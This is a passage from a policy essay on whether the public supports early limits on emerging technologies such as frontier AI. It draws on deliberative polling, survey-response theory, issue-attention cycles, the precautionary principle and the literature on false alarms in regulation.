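Researchers who study new technologies have also proposed ways for the public to take part early. The American political scientist David Guston, in *Understanding 'Anticipatory Governance'* (2014), describes anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread across society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines exploring several plausible futures, consulting the public, and bringing social scientists into the laboratory while researchers are still making choices. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a closely related idea, responsible innovation, in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). They ask scientists to anticipate effects, examine their own purposes, include the public and change course in response. Both approaches are meant to give affected people the say that Collingridge's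 remedy left out.

Stilgoe and his colleagues describe a case in which research was limited before the technology had done any damage. In 2011 British researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but the test was a step towards spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. Their funders had set up a panel to assess whether the team had considered the wider consequences and listened to the public. The panel wanted more work on both, and the funders postponed the flight. The team cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people connected with the project. The limit was fairly easy to accept, since no company was selling the technology and no customer was waiting for it.

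A harder test is whether ordinary people will accept a cost after deliberating, and some of the best evidence comes from electricity. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer again. Electric utilities in Texas held several of these polls between 1996 and 1998. Fishkin reports that, averaged across the polls, the share of participants willing to pay more on their monthly bill for renewable energy rose from 52 per cent to 84 per cent. In 1999 Texas passed a law requiring more renewable power. The sums were small and nobody had to pay on the spot, but participants' stated willingness to pay for a mostly future benefit still rose considerably.

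The same method has been used for AI, though on a milder question than whether to license or pause frontier systems. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that draw on a user's earlier conversations, provided that the user knows. Meta sponsored the event and makes such chatbots. The result suggests that deliberation can make people more comfortable with a technology as well as more cautious, so those who recommend it as a route to early limits may find that participants reject such limits.

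Deliberation is also limited in scale. The few hundred participants may come to accept a burden, but the millions who will bear it have not heard the arguments.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim that stories about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except for half of those in the second experiment, who were in Britain. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

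The table shows the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing. "Capability" means how capable participants thought AI was of causing the harm. The second experiment replaced that question with separate ones about likelihood and impact, and the third included all three.

| What participants rated | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
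|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The significance labels are adjusted because, with 69 hypotheses, some would appear to succeed by luck. The extinction headlines slightly raised concern about extinction, by about 7 per cent of the scale's range in February. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only hint of distraction, and it did not reappear in June. In that last experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

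A survey by Clearer Thinking asked about 16 worries over AI and found that one dominant factor linked them all. People who worry about one danger tend to worry about the others, so a warning about extinction may add to a general unease. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the charge that such warnings distract from immediate concerns. Attention to those concerns has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. The charge could still be right about institutions, since *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether funders and regulators have shifted their attention.

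The result offers modest support for the view that warnings can be enough. The participants came from a paid online panel, balanced for ideology and gender. They read a few headlines once, and the article reports no later check on whether the effect lasted. It also focuses mostly on what people believed about AI rather than whether they would accept a limit on it.

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a similar warning at much greater length. Nate Soares, who had doubted in 2022 that warning shots would change much, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event.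 Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys with responses that the researchers could match.

Before the talk, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median was 70 per cent. That jump exaggerates the change, because people chose from bands such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the median moved up one band. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

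Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for those 35 changes, favouring a 29 in 35 chance of an upward move over an equal chance of moving up or down. This is strong evidence that the people who moved mostly moved upwards, but we can't tell from it whether they were persuaded by the arguments or wanted to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. This is what one would expect if the talk gave newcomers information that the others already had, though the groups are very small.

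The main difficulty is that the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Agreement that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority" started at 93 per cent, which left little room for persuasion, and rose to 96 per cent. Respondents did not have to rank AI against the economy or health care, so the question measured support more than priority. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and they did not survey the audience again weeks later.

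Trippenbach and colleagues were much less hopeful about the same kind of message. They tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that extinction had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. The lead author works for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public over AI, so he had good reason to find out which messages work.

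Their search data also suggest that visible harm draws more public interest than warnings do. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and that year's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

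## The view that early support is wide but weak

Hardly anyone was searching for "AI regulation" in 2023, yet most people say yes when pollsters ask whether AI needs regulating. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports strong agreement in all seven countries surveyed in December 2025, including China, India and the United States. People who hold the third view accept that these answers are sincere but doubt that they show much about what people will defend.

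### Answers from the top of the head

The American political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known version of this doubt in his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people do not have a settled opinion on each issue. They have reasons on both sides, which he called considerations, and answer pollsters based on whichever come to mind. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, quotes his remark that most of what pollsters measure "does not exist except in the presence of a pollster". In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) assumed that most people are in two minds about most political issues, and used this to explain why people often change their answers from one survey to the next and why trivial changes in a question can alter the result.

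In Zaller's model people first receive arguments, mostly from politicians and other elites through the news. They then accept or reject them. Someone who knows enough about politics to recognise an argument as the other side's will usually reject it. Finally, when a pollster asks, they sample from the considerations they have kept. In its simplest form:

*Chance of saying yes = reasons in favour ÷ (reasons in favour + reasons against)*

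Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each have six reasons in favour of AI rules and two against, so each has a 75 per cent chance of saying yes. Democratic leaders then put out four new arguments for the rules, and Republican leaders put out four against. Both voters follow politics closely, and each accepts only their own side's arguments. The Democrat now has ten reasons in favour and two against, and an 83 per cent chance of saying yes. The Republican has six of each, and a 50 per cent chance. A gap of 33 points has opened, although neither has learned anything from a neutral source about how dangerous AI is. A third voter who ignores politics hears none of these arguments and stays at 75 per cent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare draw the same conclusion from the model, that when party leaders polarise, only attentive partisans follow them.

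In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Among those who wanted American troops to stay in Iraq, 89 per cent did not back government action on global warming, compared with 37 per cent of those who wanted the troops to leave. The war has no obvious connection to the climate, so the most likely explanation is that people learned both positions from the same leaders. Zaller admits that a single survey can't rule out another explanation, such as shared values.

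AI regulation may not have become a partisan issue yet. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, and "about the same" was a more common answer for AI regulation than for any other area. The centre suggests this is because the issue is new and has no established party lines. If so, the agreement could end once party lines form.

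### The issue-attention cycle

Even without a party split, people may simply stop thinking about the subject. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, wrote at a time when American concern about the environment had grown much faster than the environment had changed. He thought that most domestic problems went through the same five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem already exists and some experts are alarmed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when people later take an interest.
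2. Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People are also confident that the government can fix the problem fairly soon.
3. They gradually learn what a solution would cost. It would take a lot of money and some real sacrifices, often because the problem comes from something that many people like. Cars cause smog, but millions of people want to drive.
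4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others are bored. Usually another problem is reaching the second stage by then.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of the article, points to a similar pattern in Gallup's surveys about the country's most important problem. Economic conditions are a constant concern, while most other issues come and go. Zaller's model offers one explanation. In a passage quoted in the Niskanen Center's *How to Change Public Opinion*, he wrote that considerations that have gone unused for a long time "may be completely inaccessible". A voter who had several reasons to worry about AI during a week of bad news may not think of any of them six months later.

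Downs did not think that every problem went through the cycle. Those that did had three characteristics: they usually hurt a minority, often less than 15 per cent of the population; they came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority; and they had nothing exciting about them, or no longer did. Suicides after conversations with chatbots fit the first two, since few families have suffered in this way and millions of people find chatbots useful. The third is less certain, because companies keep releasing new systems that give reporters something to write about. Widespread job losses would not fit the first.

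Downs described harm that already existed when the public noticed it, while the largest fears about frontier AI concern harm that has not happened. The public could become alarmed, learn what a solution would require and lose interest before the danger arrived. But a short period of alarm may be enough if the government creates an agency that outlasts it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running poverty programmes in 1972, after poverty had faded as a public issue.

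### The public as thermostat

Support for "more regulation" can also fall because people have got what they wanted. Pollsters often ask whether the government should do more or less, and the answer depends on what it is already doing. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, calls this answer a relative preference:

*Relative preference = preferred level − current policy*

Suppose 100 voters each have a preferred level of AI regulation, from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban). Ten prefer level 1, fifteen level 3, twenty level 5, thirty-five level 7 and twenty level 9, so the median voter prefers level 7. The table shows how the poll changes as the government passes two laws and voters' preferences stay the same.

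| Regulation in force | Want more | Want less | Median voter's relative preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, before the first law | 90 | 10 | 7 − 2 = +5 |
| Level 6, after the first law | 55 | 45 | 7 − 6 = +1 |
| Level 8, after the second law | 20 | 80 | 7 − 8 = −1 |

A fall in support for more AI regulation after a law passes doesn't show that support was weak. After the first law, support falls from 90 to 55 per cent, which a newspaper could report as a collapse. But 75 of the 100 voters are closer to level 6 than to level 2, so they would rather keep the law than repeal it. To find out whether support was weak, a pollster would have to ask about the law itself, or find another way to tell whether the preferred level had dropped.

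Wlezien tested the idea on American federal spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured net support as the percentage of people who said the government spent too little on something, minus the percentage who said it spent too much. When Congress raised defence appropriations by 1 per cent after inflation, net support for defence spending fell by about 2.7 points, other things being equal. The same rise in total social spending reduced net support by only 0.18 points, and he found no reliable response for most individual social programmes. He attributed this to people hearing much less about those budgets than about defence.

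AI rules are probably closer to the social programmes. Many voters would not notice a law on testing frontier systems and might keep saying that the government does too little. The level of policy people want can also change. When net dislike of the Soviet Union rose by 10 points, net support for defence spending rose by nearly 7 points that year and about 6 more the next. An AI accident could similarly raise demand for regulation, which might hide the drop that a new law would otherwise cause. Wlezien had only fifteen years of data on defence, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

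Opinion about AI may show the same kind of judgment. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 German survey of 1,506 people, conducted when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the proposed rules were adequate. It also depended on their politics, which fits Zaller's account.

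### Questions that name no cost

People who have never thought about AI regulation will still usually answer a question about it, because in ordinary conversation being asked a question implies that you should have an answer. If the question mentions only the danger, the reasons that come to mind will mostly be reasons to say yes. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", which mentions neither a price nor a delay. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation, and nearly 8 in 10 called it extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

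Wording does not always affect support. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, tried different framings in four issue areas and found that they changed support in two.

Some polls do mention a drawback of caution about AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes an earlier Fox poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) made a similar comparison. Most voters chose caution in both. This counts against the third view, but the drawback in these questions falls on the country as a whole. Joan, the Ohio bookkeeper, could have chosen caution in both polls and still objected to paying more for her software.

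### What the view predicts for AI

Someone who thinks early support is wide but weak should expect four things, and could be right about some and wrong about others.

1. **AI will stay a low priority.** Most voters will favour rules, but few will mention AI when someone asks what matters most to them. The early signs are mixed. AI Directory relays an Ipsos pollster's comment from spring 2026 that voters did not raise it first, while Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that it outranked guns, climate change and abortion.
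2. **Party gaps will grow**, starting among people who follow politics closely. According to Change Research, Donald Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have already argued that regulation could cost America its lead. Verasight found that both parties favoured some regulation in 2026 but that Democrats wanted significantly more.
3. **Support will fall when a pollster names a cost**, and presumably further when respondents would have to pay it themselves.
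4. **Concern will fade after each incident.** It may jump for a few weeks, but AI will then drop back to roughly its old place among voters' priorities.

### What weak support can still do

Zaller came to think that his book had left out much of what matters in public opinion. Some opinions, which the political scientist V. O. Key called latent, barely appear in polls but would become powerful if a politician provoked them. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him from office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no deep commitment to preventing this, but he acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may have been right. A president who blocks AI testing may likewise worry less about today's polls than about how voters would react after a disaster that testing might have prevented.

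Leaders also choose their positions partly by guessing what the public will want, so some of the influence that seems to come from leaders began with voters. And people can sometimes judge an argument without a party's help. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* argues that American opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the pattern Zaller's model predicts.

Party cues may also matter less than the survey answers suggest. Zaller cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. If so, a Republican who starts telling pollsters that he opposes AI rules might not punish a Republican senator who votes for them. Support that comes from party leaders would also be less valuable, because it would have little effect on how people vote.

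Majorities that hold across many different questions are better evidence of a real preference. Besides their general question, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals for governing AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was about as strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, though it was not statistically significant in China. It did not vary with left-right ideology.

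Respondents rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as broad support for regulation, but it could also mean that many people are agreeable when they answer surveys. Agreeableness cannot explain the 12-point gap, because choosing one proposal meant turning down another. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that required safeguards won all six of its forced choices, including one against no regulation and one against a ban. The institute favours regulation, so its wording deserves more scrutiny than most. A sceptic could still reply that Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not mention what they would cost, and that ideology made little difference because few leaders had yet told people which side to take.

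The low priority voters give AI could also help either side. In Zaller's later account, parties are largely coalitions of interest groups and activists who care intensely about particular policies, and most voters accept policies they care little about in return for the ones they want. If few people choose candidates for their AI policies, an organised group has more room to persuade a senator either way. AI companies have an advantage because each knows what a rule would cost it, while the people the rule would protect are scattered and mostly unaware of it. Campaigners for oversight also have an advantage, since Verasight found that voters, especially primary voters, were more supportive of oversight than non-voters.

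## The view that early control is usually a mistake

People who hold the fourth view are less interested in how strong public support for oversight is, because they doubt that it is a good guide to policy. They think people often accept early limits out of fear, and that officials should resist the demand for them. They care about safety too, but they think societies have mostly become safer by using new things, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it, and that premature rules prevent this.

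### Trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended this idea four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, in a letter of 1 April 1979 to the journal that had published his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) objected to what he thought opponents of nuclear power wanted, a rule that nobody could try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

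He assumed that people learn mainly from errors. The first models of a machine are unreliable, and later ones are safer because somebody found the faults. He also thought that people can imagine far more dangers than actually occur, so guarding against all of them would be ruinously expensive and would use up the money and skill a society needs when something unexpected happens. Because only large organisations could afford the precautions, small competitors would disappear and everyone would depend on the same few designs.

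Wildavsky called preventing harms "anticipation" and the ability to recover from surprises "resilience". He wanted governments to use both, guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they arise. He even said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. His position on nuclear power is close to Collingridge's advice to keep several options open, although people usually cite Collingridge in favour of early control and Wildavsky against it.

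In 1988 Wildavsky expanded the argument into a book, *Searching for Safety*. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, he preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Testing the 1937 elixir for toxicity would probably have met that standard. Restricting leaded petrol would not have, since nobody could measure what small doses did, so Wildavsky's approach would have been to sell it and watch for trouble. That is roughly what happened. Trial and error depends on somebody noticing the error, and the United States took about sixty years to correct its mistake with leaded petrol.

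Short had other objections. Societies discovered many hazards because governments were monitoring for them, so anticipation deserves some of the credit for greater safety. Backups protect a system only if they don't fail together, which is hard to ensure in large, tightly connected systems. The people who gain from an experiment are often not the ones it injures.

Wildavsky had already accepted the most important exception. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. If a chatbot invents a legal case for one law firm, the error is useful because other firms learn to check. But if thousands of firms rely on the same model, they may all suffer the same fault at once, and if humans lost control of an AI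 system, they might not get another chance. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strong for ordinary uses of AI but much weaker for the worst feared failures of frontier systems.

### Permissionless innovation

In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer turned this outlook into a default rule that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless somebody can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that society can handle most problems afterwards, through lawsuits, competition, public education and narrow rules, and that governments that plan around the worst case prevent the best outcomes from happening. His favourite example is the internet. In the 1990s American companies could launch online services without asking a regulator first, and he credits this freedom for much of their later success.

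The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, applied similar reasoning to generative AI. AEI (2024) argued that existing risk frameworks, which grew out of the precautionary principle, suit older "big data" systems better than large language models. It recommended rules for particular applications instead of one general law. An agency that regulates medical chatbots, for example, knows what kind of mistake to look for. But rules on applications would miss any danger that arises while a company is still training or testing a model.

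Permissionless innovation also relies heavily on the courts. Short points out that American injury law has done little to deter companies from causing harms that take years to appear. A child who did badly at school in 1960 because of lead in the air had nobody to sue and would not have known there was a reason to. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the company responsible long before it had paid for the damage.

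Wildavsky had the opposite complaint about the courts. He thought they had made companies liable so readily that injury law worked like advance regulation, with cities and manufacturers spending heavily to avoid being sued. Both complaints can be right about different harms, but together they raise a difficulty for Thierer, because liability severe enough to deter a company from taking a very large risk also discourages experiments.

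### Risks on every side

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle "leads in no direction at all", and he made the case most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticizes the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that every course of action carries some such risk, including doing nothing, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option.

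In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. The government had proposed cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But spending money on regulation may also cause deaths, because it leaves people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates range from one death for every $7 million to one for every $50 million, or between 4 and 29 deaths for $200 million. The new limit might therefore save 100 people and cause 4 deaths, or save 6 and cause 29. Sunstein notes that researchers dispute the link between spending and deaths, but strong precaution requires people to take disputed dangers seriously.

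Frances Kelsey used the power to delay approval to keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the same power keeps useful drugs from patients who need them. Those patients are hard to identify, so they get less attention than people whom a bad drug has injured. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appeals to people largely because they look at one risk at a time and mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size.

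People also tend to ignore probability when an outcome frightens them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report two experiments in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. In the first, participants read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in water and said how much they would pay to remove the risk. The amount did not vary even when the risk was ten times larger. In the second, participants said they would want about the same payment to face a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to face a certain one.

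Sunstein's logical argument succeeds against the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, but he calls the weak version in the Rio Declaration "unobjectionable". Few people who want companies to test frontier AI need anything stronger. The risks on each side are also not necessarily equal, and Sunstein wants regulators to pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on his book, accepts much of his criticism but finds his own proposals deficient, partly because of familiar problems with cost-benefit analysis.

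### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how fear can spread from one person to many until it produces a law. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a danger, the more examples come to mind, and the more likely it seems.

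Suppose Ann has headaches and tells her neighbours that the water is bad. Ben has noticed nothing, but he assumes Ann has a reason and repeats her claim. Carla hears it from both of them and counts two pieces of evidence, although there is only one. Dan has read a reassuring laboratory report but keeps quiet because he doesn't want to seem callous about Ann's headaches. A newcomer to the street would find that everyone who mentions the water thinks it is dangerous. This is an informational cascade, because Ben and Carla are following what others seem to know, and also a reputational cascade, because Dan is protecting his standing. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who set out to start such a process "availability entrepreneurs".

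Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. The town built a school there and more than 200 houses around it. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. Newspapers reported children with burns and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in some basements, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in early 1978 that these levels were no threat.

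That summer Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, went door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and urged residents to report every symptom to officials, even two more pimples than last month. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. People who questioned the danger risked being accused of a cover-up. In May 1980 the New York Times gave front-page coverage to a study that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. The EPA's reviewers had not yet checked the study, and scientists later discredited it. After the coverage, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

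Congress passed the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites in 1980, with $1.6 billion for the first five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, although Downs's cycle would suggest that their concern should have faded. Yet later studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone. If they are right, the case also complicates the view that oversight follows visible harm, because the people demanding the law thought they could see the harm.

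Although the harm was unproven, a family living beside 21,000 tons of chemical waste in 1978 had good reason to worry. The EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned dumps before the publicity began, so in Kingdon's terms Gibbs opened a policy window for an existing proposal. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-neglected problems. They want more peer review, a public database of risks and better protection for officials against sudden public pressure, and say that this need not mean less regulation.

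A cascade can also spread reassurance. If everyone on the street seems calm, a worried resident may decide her worry is unfounded, and a company can encourage that belief. In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the theory the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. He invests in AI companies, so he has more reason to notice cascades of fear than of optimism.

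### Earlier resistance and earlier panics

Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) examines about six centuries of resistance to innovation, from coffee and the printing press to recorded music and genetically modified crops. Juma found that people often opposed a technology because they expected to lose income, status or a way of life, and then presented their objection as a matter of public safety or morals. American dairy farmers objected to margarine in this way. Congress taxed it from 1886 to 1950, and some states required manufacturers to dye it pink to put off buyers.

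Margarine supports this view less well than it first appears to. Many twentieth-century brands contained trans fats, which turned out to cause heart disease, and in 2015 American regulators moved to eliminate the main source of them from food. The dairy lobby had known nothing about this, and its arguments against margarine were self-interested and mostly bad, but that didn't make the product safe. Juma also chose technologies that people now take for granted, and a history of resistance to asbestos would support a different conclusion. He wanted governments to spread the benefits of new technologies more widely and help the people who would lose from them, rather than ignore opponents.

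The psychologist Amy Orben described a shorter cycle in 2020. In her account, a new technology worries parents, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start over because they have no general theory to apply. By the time they have useful results, the public is worrying about something newer. In 1941 a researcher reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar alarms followed over television, video games and social media. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning that psychologists risk becoming accomplices to "a never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics".

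Orben mainly criticises the research and doesn't establish that each fear was false. If good evidence always arrives after a technology has spread, that is half of Collingridge's dilemma. Fear may also fade for reasons unrelated to safety. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a new technology were less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, but cautioned that this doesn't show that any particular technology is harmless. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some worries about AI will fade, as earlier privacy scares over portable cameras and drones did. Some probably will, but people can also get used to a harmful technology, as drivers did with leaded petrol.

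### Counting false alarms

Famous panics are as unreliable a sample as famous disasters, so it is better to collect alleged false alarms and check them. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner set out to do this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The European Environment Agency published an expanded account, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in 2013. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases. Most came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation.

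To count as a false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. A government must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their verdicts on the 88 cases were:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
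| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The rule traded one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a disease of maize and swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu resembling the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of a possible link with a rare neurological disease. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly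 discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They admit that the coding involved judgment, and Cox argues in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they called many uncertain risks real without evidence of harm. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as causes. They put Love Canal in their "real" category, although Kuran and Sunstein use it as their leading example of a costly mistake. The 32 unsettled cases matter even more, because if all of them turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms instead of 4, though governments may not have regulated all of them.

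The review is good evidence that critics of precaution have used many weak examples. It can't show how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases weren't a random sample of all precautionary rules. It also has little to do with holding back new technologies. Two of the four false alarms led the government to vaccinate people and plant extra maize, and the saccharin rule was a warning label on an old product. Only food irradiation fits the fourth view's main complaint. The list would also miss any product that nobody developed because of a rule.

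### The argument from rivalry

Even someone who thinks a danger is real may oppose a limit because other countries would ignore it. On this argument, if one country slows down, a less careful rival will take the lead and develop the same technology anyway. This argument can be effective. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, says that the voluntary assurances American AI companies gave the Biden administration in 2023 had largely disappeared, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a powerful model in early 2025.

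The argument that early control would let a rival get ahead depends on the assumptions that the rival will continue whatever happens, that it is less careful, and that being ahead reduces the danger. The first assumption can be wrong. The scientists who wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The rival can make the same argument, and then each country can use the other's haste to justify its own. Being ahead helps if the main danger is a hostile state with powerful AI, but much less if the danger is that whoever builds the system loses control of it.

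The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, raised similar concerns in its analysis of the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. It expected the White House, which wants American companies to lead the world, to resist broad AI rules, and thought narrower agreements on privacy, surveillance or autonomous weapons were more likely. It warned that the urge to "do something" about chatbots and children could produce bad laws, and feared that one state's rules on AI models could in effect govern the whole country. It said that towns should be free to reject data centres but that a national ban would be a mistake, and pointed to Google's plan to spend $15 billion on data centres in Malaysia. An American company would still own those data centres, though an American town that wanted the jobs would lose out.

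Cato's willingness to let towns decide fits Wildavsky's view well, since other towns can learn from the results. Its use of public opinion is less convincing. It stressed that hardly any voters named AI as their most important issue, then called it "concerning" that majorities in several states thought AI would hurt society. If Cato treats low concern as evidence that voters don't want rules and high concern as panic, no poll could count in favour of oversight.

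### When delay pays

Much of the disagreement fits into one comparison. Delaying a technology is worthwhile when

*(chance of disaster without the delay − chance with it) × loss from the disaster > benefits forgone*

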